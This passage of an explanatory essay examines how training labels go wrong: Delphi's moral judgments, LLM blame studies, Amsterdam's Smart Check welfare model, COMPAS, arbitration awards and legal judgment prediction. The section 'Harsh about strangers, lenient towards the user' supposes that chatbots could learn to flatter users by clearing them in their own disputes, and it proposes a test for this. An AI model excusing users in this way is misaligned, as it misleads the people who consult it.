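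They take this to mean that the model had learned people's aspirations as well as the world's injustices. Alternatively, the first wording may mix two questions. Someone who denies that homeless people "have" a right may be making a factual claim, sometimes a correct one, about how the world treats them. Bhargava and colleagues found a similar gap between language models' answers about what is likely and their answers about what should happen.

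The website's operators added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards they added three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. The researchers also built two revised systems.

To build Delphi+, Delphi's developers took 78,131 queries from the public website, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and had at least three annotators check and correct Delphi's answer to each. Training on the corrections reduced the failure rate on the rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the test statements were worded with "should".

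The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written principles in four steps:

1. It paraphrases the situation and breaks it into parts. "Mass genocide for the greater good" contains "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges each version and each part, and a separate program checks them against ten principles, such as "do not kill".
3. The program marks every pair of judgments that contradict each other.
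4. It discards the judgments that fit worst with the rest and takes its verdict from the remaining ones. In this example, the verdict is negative.

Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult questions from the website and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. A reader can also see which principle or part led to the verdict, which the original Delphi did not show.

### An opinion poll or a verdict

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that better data would not have solved Delphi's basic problem. At best, such a model gives the same result as polling its labellers at the time they labelled the data. Averaging many guesses at the weight of an ox comes close to the truth because the ox has a weight that can be measured, but moral questions have no answer that can be measured in this way. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced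 views of Roma, and a model that averaged their judgments would repeat the prejudice.

Delphi also presented its output as verdicts rather than as a poll. "It's wrong" is a statement about what people should do, whatever the designers intended, so Talat and colleagues regard the model as normative. Conflicting answers from diverse annotators are informative if the aim is to describe opinion, but they can't all be right as verdicts. People work through such conflicts by arguing, and views on slavery and homosexuality changed because some people disputed what the majority believed. Someone who disagrees with Delphi has no one to argue with, since no crowd worker, researcher or company takes responsibility for a particular answer.

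Jiang and colleagues reply that they built Delphi to predict moral judgments, not to establish moral truth. They published the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also defend learning from examples, because researchers who start from principles have to choose the principles themselves, while judgments from many people leave less room for the researchers' own values. They take this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find moral patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should in turn correct those judgments. Delphi-Hybrid is an early attempt to learn from people's judgments and also correct them with principles.

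The reply is a better defence of the dataset than of the website. A platform might reasonably want to know how its members will react to a post, and a prediction of opinion suits that purpose. The output should then read something like "about 80% of these annotators would call this rude", with a description of the annotators. Delphi's output included neither the percentage nor the group, so its predictions looked like verdicts.

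The repairs also go beyond predicting annotators' judgements. The rights test counts any denial of a right as an error, even if most of the annotators would have denied it too. This moral standard is sensible, but it comes from the Universal Declaration and the researchers' decision to use it. Jiang and colleagues accept that some such choices are unavoidable. An operator who makes them openly can at least defend them, which answers part of the complaint about accountability.

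### Current language models and everyday blame

Comparing language models with the forum is difficult because their training data includes its posts, so a model may have memorised how people voted. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* therefore uses 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, later than many models' known training data. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, researchers had a model retell each story in neutral language and then asked it three times whether the result came from the forum. Only 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) passed all three checks. These are safer to test on, but they may be unusual, because quarrels typical of the forum are the easiest to recognise.

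Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected new human ratings instead in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They took 450 short scenarios from Social Chemistry and asked 871 people in an online survey how wrong each act was, how the people involved would feel, and what observers would and should do. At least three people rated each scenario.

Every scenario came with a rule of thumb from the original annotators that condemned the act, but the new raters found only 73% of the acts morally wrong and 78% socially inappropriate. Social Chemistry also supplied most of Delphi's training examples.

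Six language models answered the same questions. GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Gemma-3-12B, whose weights anyone can download, rated the acts as more wrong than people did. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro gave ratings close to people's, and Claude-4.5-Opus rated the acts as less wrong than people did. The three downloadable models were also much smaller than leading commercial systems usually are, so their size could explain their harsher ratings as well as their training could. All six models predate the newest releases.

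The models differed from people more consistently when they predicted how observers would react. People expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of their answers, colleagues and acquaintances in 38%, and strangers in 60%. The models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. A model can judge an act mildly and still expect too harsh a response to it, as Claude-4.5-Opus did.

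Rai and colleagues suggest that online text contains more outrage than everyday life, or that later training rewards firm answers and open condemnation, but they tested neither explanation. Models trained on descriptive labels were also too harsh in the dress-code experiment, though the reasons may not apply here. The human answers are an imperfect standard because they record what people expect others to do, and people may overestimate that too.

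All six models also gave a narrower range of answers than people. Rai and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers at each point on the scale. For example, H would be 1.61 if people spread their answers evenly over five points, and 0.67 if a model gave one middle answer 60% of the time and its neighbour 40%. People's ratings were spread fairly evenly from weak to strong, while the models' clustered in the middle, and the difference was significant for every model. Some of this difference is expected, because the human figures pool hundreds of people, and one person's answers would probably also vary less than a crowd's.

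Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 and 100 American annotators to estimate what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, a quarter of them from the forum. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.11 to 0.16 among the models, depending on the prompt, and −0.03 among the people. The models therefore agreed with each other more than the people did, but were still far from unanimous.

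Nine of the 11 were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and all 11 were closest to people without children. Eight were closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to those earning under $30,000. With only 100 annotators, some of these groups must be small, so the result for age is more convincing than the one for income. The age result fits with Reddit's users being young, but doesn't show that Reddit caused it.

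The layout of the prompt also affected how closely the models matched human answers. On the forum's rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were on average 1.66 steps from the most common human answer on a five-step scale. Putting descriptions of the options in a table reduced that distance to 0.56 steps, but increased it from 0.81 to 1.12 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Harsh about strangers, lenient towards the user

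Rai and colleagues' scenarios are about other people, with names like James and Patricia, but someone who consults a chatbot about a quarrel usually writes "I". Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and a user who asks "was I wrong?" may prefer to hear that they weren't. A model could therefore learn to excuse the user while still judging James harshly for the same act.

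It could even do both in one conversation, because whether the user was at fault and how others will react are separate questions. A model might assure someone that they were right to skip a colleague's wedding and also exaggerate how much the office will gossip about it.

To test a model for leniency, a researcher could give it three accounts of each quarrel, one from each party and one from an outsider describing the same facts. If the model clears each party when that party is telling the story, it is siding with the user. The outsider's account shows how strict the model is when neither party is asking. Agreement with the forum's votes can't rule out leniency, because the voters also read only the poster's side. If they are too easy on posters, a model that matches their votes perfectly will be too easy on its users.

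## Welfare applications in Amsterdam: past investigations as labels

Amsterdam trained a model on the findings of its own welfare investigators, then used it to choose whose applications they should look into next. These labels could therefore have consequences for applicants, whereas votes on a forum rarely affect the people being blamed.

Investigators can ask for an applicant's bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Amsterdam visited every applicant until 2007. Now a caseworker reads each application and passes those that look suspicious to investigators. More than half of the resulting investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.

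In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 inputs. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, they covered the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender and nationality, and dropped age after the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The model scored each application from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.56 meant the application was "worthy of investigation". An employee then checked whether each flagged application did need investigating.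 If so, a second employee investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

### What "worthy of investigation" meant

The labels came from about 3,400 earlier investigations by city employees. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model, says the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. In the later pilot, employees had a checklist of six questions for reviewing the model's selections, but that checklist did not define the labels used to train the model.

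The label "worthy of investigation" covers much more than fraud. An investigation could end in a rejection, a lower payment or a request to correct the paperwork, and none of these requires intent to deceive. Someone who forgot an old savings account could get the same label as someone who hid one.

The phrase is also ambiguous about timing. Suppose a bank statement shows an unexplained deposit of €2,000, and the investigator learns that it was a loan from the applicant's sister, which the applicant had no duty to report. The application was worth investigating when the caseworker saw the deposit, but the investigation found nothing wrong. One employee could reasonably label the application "worthy" and another "not worthy".

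The Participation Council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, and caseworkers had flagged around 7% of beneficiaries. But more than half of the training examples had the label "worthy of investigation".

### The first test and the reweighting

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

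The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite pattern, with Dutch nationals and women wrongly flagged more often.

To reduce the model's bias by nationality, the engineers reweighted the training data. A weight multiplies the penalty for getting an example wrong, so the model learns more from examples with a high weight. In a common version of the method, the weight is the number of examples there would be if the label were unrelated to the group, divided by the actual number. Suppose the data has 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and that half of all 2,000 are "worthy":

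| Group | "Worthy" | "Not worthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 400 examples, weight 1.25 | 600 examples, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 600 examples, weight 0.83 | 400 examples, weight 1.25 |

After weighting, each of the four cells counts as 500 examples, and nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

On the test data, reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The engineers had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that reweighting widened that gap. The city said its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

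Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, objected that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking every combination would soon leave too few people in each group to measure anything.

Reweighting also leaves every label unchanged. If employees had been too strict with non-Western applicants, the method would push the model in the right direction on average, but the files they had misjudged would still be labelled wrongly. If the difference between the groups was real, reweighting would lead the model to miss some errors by non-Western applicants and flag some Western applicants who had made none. The bias test could not show which was true, because it used employees' judgments as the standard.

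### The pilot

The city ran Smart Check on live applications between April and August 2023, though Lighthouse says the pilot began in June. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%), according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG, het EVRM* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article in a Dutch law journal.

The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people without Dutch nationality. Lighthouse also found that the number of investigations rose, while the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation was almost the same as under the manual process.

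openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, gives a more favourable account. According to its summary of the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced the number of false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts can't both be right about the same stage of the process. If there were more investigations and the same share of them were justified, the number of unjustified ones must have gone up. The city may have counted false positives after an employee had removed some of the flagged applications, while Lighthouse counted the model's own selections. A direct comparison was no longer possible because, as Lighthouse notes, Smart Check had fully replaced the manual selection, so there were no caseworkers' verdicts on the same applications.

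The city's uncertainty about bias is easier to understand. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. With numbers this small, a difference of 20 could easily be due to chance, and differences between smaller groups could be even more easily.

Too many flags is a simpler problem with a likely cause. The model had learned from examples of which about half were "worthy", so it expected to see that proportion among new applications too. If only 7% of those were really worthy, an application with a score of 0.56 would have a true probability of about 9%:

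odds in training = 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27

odds among new applications = 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096, a probability of about 9%

This assumes that worthy applications looked the same in both sets of data, and that unworthy ones did too. Lighthouse agrees that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but it might not have made the errors equal.

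Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. Some staff had wanted another twelve months to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Çapkurt, also vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission that had approved the project, objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, so the city should have asked how much was acceptable. Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers whose selections the city itself had found to be biased. De Zwart argued that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk, which is a better reason to stop. An algorithm that sends more people to investigators without finding a larger share of errors is hard to defend even if it treats every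 group alike.

### People nobody investigated

Smart Check had selective labels, because the city had results only for people it had investigated. How much this matters depends partly on how engineers handle the people the city had not investigated.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 10% of the people in each group have made an error. The city investigates 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second, chosen at random within each group, and finds every error in the files it opens. It therefore finds about 40 errors in the first group and 10 in the second.

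If the engineers count everyone else as error-free, the groups appear to make errors at rates of 4% and 1%. The model would rate the first group as four times as risky, though the city had only investigated it four times as often. If the city then used the scores to choose its next investigations, it would investigate the first group even more, find more errors there and take this as confirmation.

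Amsterdam trained only on investigated cases, which avoids this mistake. In the example, investigators found errors in 40 of 400 files and 10 of 100, so the model would learn the correct rate of 10% for both groups. But caseworkers don't pick files at random. Suppose they refer people from the first group on slight grounds, and people from the second only when something is clearly wrong. Investigators might then find errors in 60 of the 400 files and 30 of the 100. The model would learn rates of 15% and 30%, so the group that caseworkers suspected more readily would look safer.

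Strict reading has the opposite effect. If the 400 files were drawn at random but investigators wrongly objected to one in ten of the 360 correct ones, they would record 76 errors instead of 40, and the first group's rate would rise to 19%.

Smart Check's first version made the opposite mistakes to the caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. Uneven suspicion among caseworkers may explain this. If they sent applications from these groups for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would have underestimated the groups' risk. Differences in how strictly investigators read the files could also have produced this pattern.

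Rotterdam's earlier system had similar problems on a larger scale. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, which used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. From 2017 to 2021 the model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included unintentional breaches.

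About half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had a "yes" label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The data outside that sample came from sources such as anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, for example all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The data for later versions also included people the model had selected. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Age nevertheless had by far the most influence on the score, and young people scored higher. Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021 after its own tests found bias it could not remove.

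### Learning from lenient judges

Research on bail, where outcomes are missing for jailed defendants, offers a partial way around selective labels. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two judges see similar people. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten a model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. Everyone in both groups was released, so their later behaviour is on record. If fewer of the model's 80 missed their court dates, the model chose better than the strict judge at the same rate of release.

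Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* and also estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They calculated that a model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The figure depends partly on those estimates, but the label itself is fairly reliable because courts record who fails to appear.

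A welfare office could use the same method in reverse. It knows the results only for people it investigated, so it would start with the caseworker who referred the most applications for investigation and let the model drop some of them. The office would have to assign files to caseworkers at random, and it would still rely on the investigators' verdicts. Court decisions are also a selective sample, since most disputes never reach a judgment.

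### COMPAS and re-arrest

COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, has a different problem. Its proxy label is re-arrest, which depends on policing as well as conduct, and an arrest can be mistaken.

The best-known criticism of COMPAS relies on a similar label. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica checked which defendants in Broward County, Florida, faced new charges within two years. Among defendants with no new charges, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with new charges, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants as lower risk.

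These are real differences in how the scores related to later charges. But a defendant who reoffended without being caught counts as a false positive if rated high-risk and as a correct prediction if rated low-risk. If the police catch Black and white offenders at different rates, the errors in predicting crime could be larger or smaller than the errors in predicting charges.

More data about each person can make this worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding an input can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the outcome of interest. They use neighbourhood as an example. Suppose two defendants each have two past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other lives in an area the police seldom visit. The second has probably committed more crimes, because each crime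 there is less likely to lead to an arrest. Living in the heavily policed area should therefore lower the estimate of a defendant's offending. But it also raises the chance of another arrest, so a model trained on re-arrest will raise the score.

They conclude that designers should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it correlates in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome. Designers can't detect this by measuring accuracy on the proxy, because the harmful input improves that accuracy. They need some knowledge of the true outcome, or at least a well-founded argument about how the proxy came about.

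Smart Check's use of earlier benefits may have raised the same problem. Someone who has received welfare before has had more dealings with the office, so its employees have had more chances to notice an irregularity. If that history made later investigators more suspicious, earlier benefits would predict the label better than they predicted actual errors.

### Why a fairness measure could not repair the label

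Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. Lighthouse calculated three others for the original model as well:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
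| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worthy of investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests that it was biased against Dutch ones. In a similar dispute with ProPublica, the company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

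The measures conflict because of a simple relationship between them:

false positive rate = r / (1 − r) × d / (1 − d) × s

Here the false positive rate is the third measure in the table, r is the share of the group with the label "worthy", d is the share of flags that are wrong, and s is the share of worthy applicants whom the model flags. The table's figures imply that r was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If d and s had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general version of this conflict for risk scores. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same r or the predictions are perfect.

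Every quantity in the formula depends on the label. Suppose that one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whom the model "correctly" flagged had done nothing to justify an investigation, but an overly strict employee had labelled them "worthy" of one. According to the labels, the model correctly flagged about 35 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, so three or four of those 35 would be false positives. The model would have wrongly flagged about 21% of the group, but the city's test would still give 17.7%.

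If the city then equalised the measured shares, non-Dutch applicants would still face more unjustified investigations. Choosing another measure from the table would not help, because all except the first depend on knowing who was really worthy of investigation. The first can be calculated without labels, but if the groups make errors at different rates, flagging them at the same rate means investigating some people on weaker grounds than others.

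The labels may also cause part of the mathematical conflict. If the true rates were 50% in both groups and strictness accounted for the gap between 47% and 60%, no trade-off would be necessary. Testing the model against the same labels cannot reveal whether this is the case.

### Investigating some people at random

A random sample would answer some of these questions. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice on Rotterdam's model from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, recommends adding random samples so that a city does not keep looking at the same kinds of people. Because suspicion plays no part in the selection, these samples show how often each group makes errors and how many errors the model misses.

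Random investigations fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If 10% of applicants make errors, randomly investigating 400 people from each of two groups would estimate each group's error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but 720 of the 800 people investigated would have made no errors. Amsterdam's pilot flagged 408 people in total, so a sample this large would have defeated the aim of investigating fewer people, at least for a while.

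A smaller sample is easier to justify but supports fewer conclusions. Checking one in ten of the 1,174 applications that the pilot did not flag would have added 117 cases. If 5% of them contained errors, the city would have found about six, enough for a rough idea of what the model was missing but not for comparing men with women or Dutch nationals with other people.

The city could limit the burden by checking documents it already has, and by promising that the results would not affect anyone's benefit, as it did in its first test. Such a check would miss income that the documents don't show, so the estimates would probably be too low.

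Random selection does not correct for employees who read some files more strictly than others. To address that, the city could have written down what makes an application worth investigating and had two employees judge the same files separately, with names and nationalities removed. If they recorded what they found, such as an undeclared account, separately from their verdicts, the city could have seen whether one of them had missed a fact or they disagreed about how serious it was. Starting with 300 of the 3,400 old files would have required no new investigations and, at an hour per reading, would have taken 600 hours of staff time.

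## Arbitration awards and court judgments as training data

Amsterdam's investigators recorded whether an application was worth investigating, but they usually didn't record an argument that an outsider could check. Arbitration awards seem to make better training data because they usually come with written reasons. An award is the decision of an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision the parties to a dispute have agreed to accept.

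In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, launched a tool that drafts awards. It handles only construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide without hearing witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). For example, a subcontractor might claim $40,000 for extra work that the builder says nobody approved. Both parties have to agree to use the tool.

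### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The tool summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The tool writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator edits the list of issues. The tool then analyses each one, and the arbitrator gives feedback.
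4. The tool drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and signs.

The parties never see the analysis in the third step or the draft in the fourth, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the developers trained the AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, refined it with "expert-labeled examples" and gave it a library of structured prompts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators tested it. The announcement doesn't identify the awards or the experts, describe the experts' instructions or report how often they agreed.

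Those instructions matter because "expert-labelled" could describe very different tasks. Two experts will usually agree on whether a paragraph contains a claim for payment, but they may well disagree on whether a builder gave a subcontractor reasonable time to fix a defect. A single label would hide that disagreement.

Saying that a model was "trained" on awards can mean that engineers adjusted its internal numbers until it reproduced them, or that they used the awards to write prompts and check the results. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. A bad award is much easier to remove from a collection of documents than from a model that has already learned from it.

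The American Arbitration Association has since opened the tool to commercial disputes. The tool still handles only claims for money and can't be used for binding arbitration in California, according to the association's *Release Notes*.

There is little evidence of how well the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works. By March 2026 it had not produced a single award, partly because both sides have to consent, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The association now advertises "early results" of 20–25% faster decisions and savings of at least 35%, but it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, where it attributed them to "early testing". It has also projected that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International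 Arbitration*, which would be 40 to 50% faster. None of these figures measures whether the drafts reach the right result.

### Disputes that settle

Most disputes never reach a ruling, and those that do are not a random sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Their argument is about courts, but it also applies to arbitration.

Suppose a contractor claims $100,000 from a building's owner, and arbitration would cost each side $15,000. The contractor will accept any settlement that beats the expected award minus the cost of getting it. The owner will pay up to the expected award plus the cost of defending the claim. If both care only about money, they fail to settle when

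contractor's estimate of winning − owner's estimate of the contractor winning > total costs / amount claimed

Here the right-hand side is $30,000 / $100,000, or 0.30. The table shows three disputes.

| Contractor's estimate | Owner's estimate | Contractor accepts at least | Owner pays at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | $80,000 | $100,000 | Settlement |
| 70% | 45% | $55,000 | $60,000 | Settlement |
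| 70% | 35% | $55,000 | $50,000 | Award |

When the evidence is clear, both sides forecast similar outcomes and settle. They are more likely to disagree widely when a case is close to the line between winning and losing. Priest and Klein showed that as the parties' forecasts become more accurate, the cases that don't settle get closer to that line, and claimants win about half of them. This would happen even if the law favoured contractors enough that they would win 80% of all disputes. A model trained on the rulings would therefore learn mostly from hard cases.

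The prediction of 50% depends on both sides forecasting equally well and having equal stakes. Priest and Klein recognised that unequal stakes would change it. An insurer that fears encouraging similar claims may settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Steven Shavell's *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) made the more general objection that if one side knows more than the other, the claimants' success rate at trial can take any value. Theodore Eisenberg's *Testing the Selection Effect* (1990) found that success rates in American federal courts varied widely between types of case, which does not fit a general rule of 50%.

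Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection is only partial, so success rates can still reveal something about the law. The objections therefore weaken the 50% prediction much more than the general claim that settlement filters cases. Some clear cases still reach an award because the owner has no money or never replies, or because the two sides are too angry to negotiate.

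Training a tool on disputes that failed to settle may do little harm if it only handles such disputes. The problem is greater for the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched in March. One party can use it alone to get a simulated decision, perhaps before making any settlement offer. Its users may include people with hopeless claims of a kind that rarely produced an award. A language model might identify such a claim from the contract, but a test on past awards would not measure how reliably it does so.

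The AI arbitrator could also change which cases reach an award. If it cut all the costs in the example by 35%, the disagreement needed to prevent a settlement would fall from 30 percentage points to 19.5. The second dispute in the table would then go to an award. Cheaper arbitration would therefore bring in clearer cases than those in the old awards.

Confidentiality may also make past awards unrepresentative. Gorer (2026) points out in *AI Arbitration* that awards are often confidential, so the training data may be incomplete or curated by the institution that holds it. If the 1,500 awards consistently favoured one reading of a common clause, the tool could repeat that reading in later drafts. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how the association chose the awards.

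Amsterdam had no results for applicants it never investigated. A settlement leaves a record, but it is a poor substitute for a ruling, because a $55,000 payment could have settled a strong claim for $60,000 or a weak one for $100,000.

### Facts written after the decision

Research on the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights, shows how the rest of a judgment can reveal its verdict. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues published the best-known early study, *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, in 2016. They took 584 judgments on torture and degrading treatment, fair trials, and private life, half of which found a violation. Their model used the frequency of words and phrases in the judgments, without the verdicts, and classified 79% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

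The sections on the facts were especially useful to the model. But the court writes those sections as part of the judgment, so whoever drafts them may already know the outcome and will include the facts needed for the reasoning. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that they used published judgments as a crude substitute for the applications and arguments that the court receives beforehand.

The same thing can happen in a construction award. An arbitrator who rejects a claim for delay might write that the contractor "gave no written notice". One who allows it might write that the contractor "told the site manager twice". Both statements could be true of the same project, but the choice between them reveals the result. This is called leakage, because information about the result has leaked into the account of the facts. A model can score well on such text by learning how arbitrators present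 facts when they are about to reject a claim. That won't help with a new dispute, where each side presents the facts in its own favour.

Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed more than 150 papers for *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023). They concluded that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. Most of the others used text that did not exist until the court had decided. They also criticise researchers for paying little attention to who would use their systems. A lawyer advising a client before a hearing has no judgment to copy the facts from.

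Some researchers have avoided the problem by using documents written before the judgment. When the European court notifies a government of an application, it often publishes its questions to the parties and a summary of the complaint, sometimes years before it rules. Medvedeva and colleagues used these documents for JURI SAYS, a website presented in 2020 that published forecasts and compared them with the court's later decisions. Court staff also write these summaries, so they are not completely neutral, but the staff can't know the final outcome when they write them.

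The American Arbitration Association could run a similar test, since it administers the cases and should have the parties' original submissions for many of them. The tool would receive only what the parties filed, and the developers would compare its draft with the award. Confidentiality would help, because a language model may have been trained on public European judgments but is less likely to have been trained on private awards that its developers had set aside for testing.

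### When the law changes

In *Sheffield and Horsham v. United Kingdom* (1998), two transgender women complained that Britain would not legally recognise their gender. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of their right to private life. Four years later, in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom*, it unanimously upheld a very similar complaint. A collection of judgments would list the first case as "no violation" and the second as "violation". Both labels record the rulings correctly, but only the second reflects the law after 2002.

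Many early experiments mixed cases from all years and set some aside at random for testing. A model could then train on judgments from 2015 and be tested on judgments from 2010, though in real use it would have no later judgments to learn from. Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling measured the effect in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020). Their models classified cases under nine articles of the Convention with an average accuracy of 75%. When they trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on the years.

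Changes in the law are only one possible cause of that drop. Different countries and kinds of complaint come before the court in different periods, and a model that relies on such patterns will also get worse with time. The same study found that a model could reach 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Surnames could help predict outcomes even if the judges were unbiased, because the judge elected for the accused state normally sits on the more important cases. A surname can therefore reveal the country, and some countries lose far more often than others.

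Later studies have more often tested models on cases decided after those in the training data. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019), by Ilias Chalkidis, Ion Androutsopoulos and Aletras, trained models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018. It still took the facts from the judgments, so the test accounted for changes over time but not for leakage. *PILOT* (2024), by Lang Cao and colleagues, looks up relevant precedents for each case and adjusts for changes over time, and both steps improved its predictions. A convincing test needs cases later than the training data, described in text written before they were decided.

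Construction awards also go out of date. Legislatures change the deadlines for payment claims, and trade bodies revise their standard contracts, so an award on an old edition may mislead an arbitrator who is applying the new one. The law differs between American states too. If the association keeps its awards in a searchable collection, it can mark each one with its date, state and contract edition and exclude those that don't apply. If it has trained the model on the awards, it may have to retrain it.

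Another weakness of arbitration awards as labels is that most of their mistakes go uncorrected. Appeal courts overturn some wrong judgments, and a researcher can remove those from a collection. But a court can normally set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as a serious breach of the agreed procedure. In Quebec, even an award with weak legal reasoning generally stands. The 1,500 awards could therefore include legally wrong decisions that still bind the parties and look exactly like correct ones.

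### An award with invented authorities

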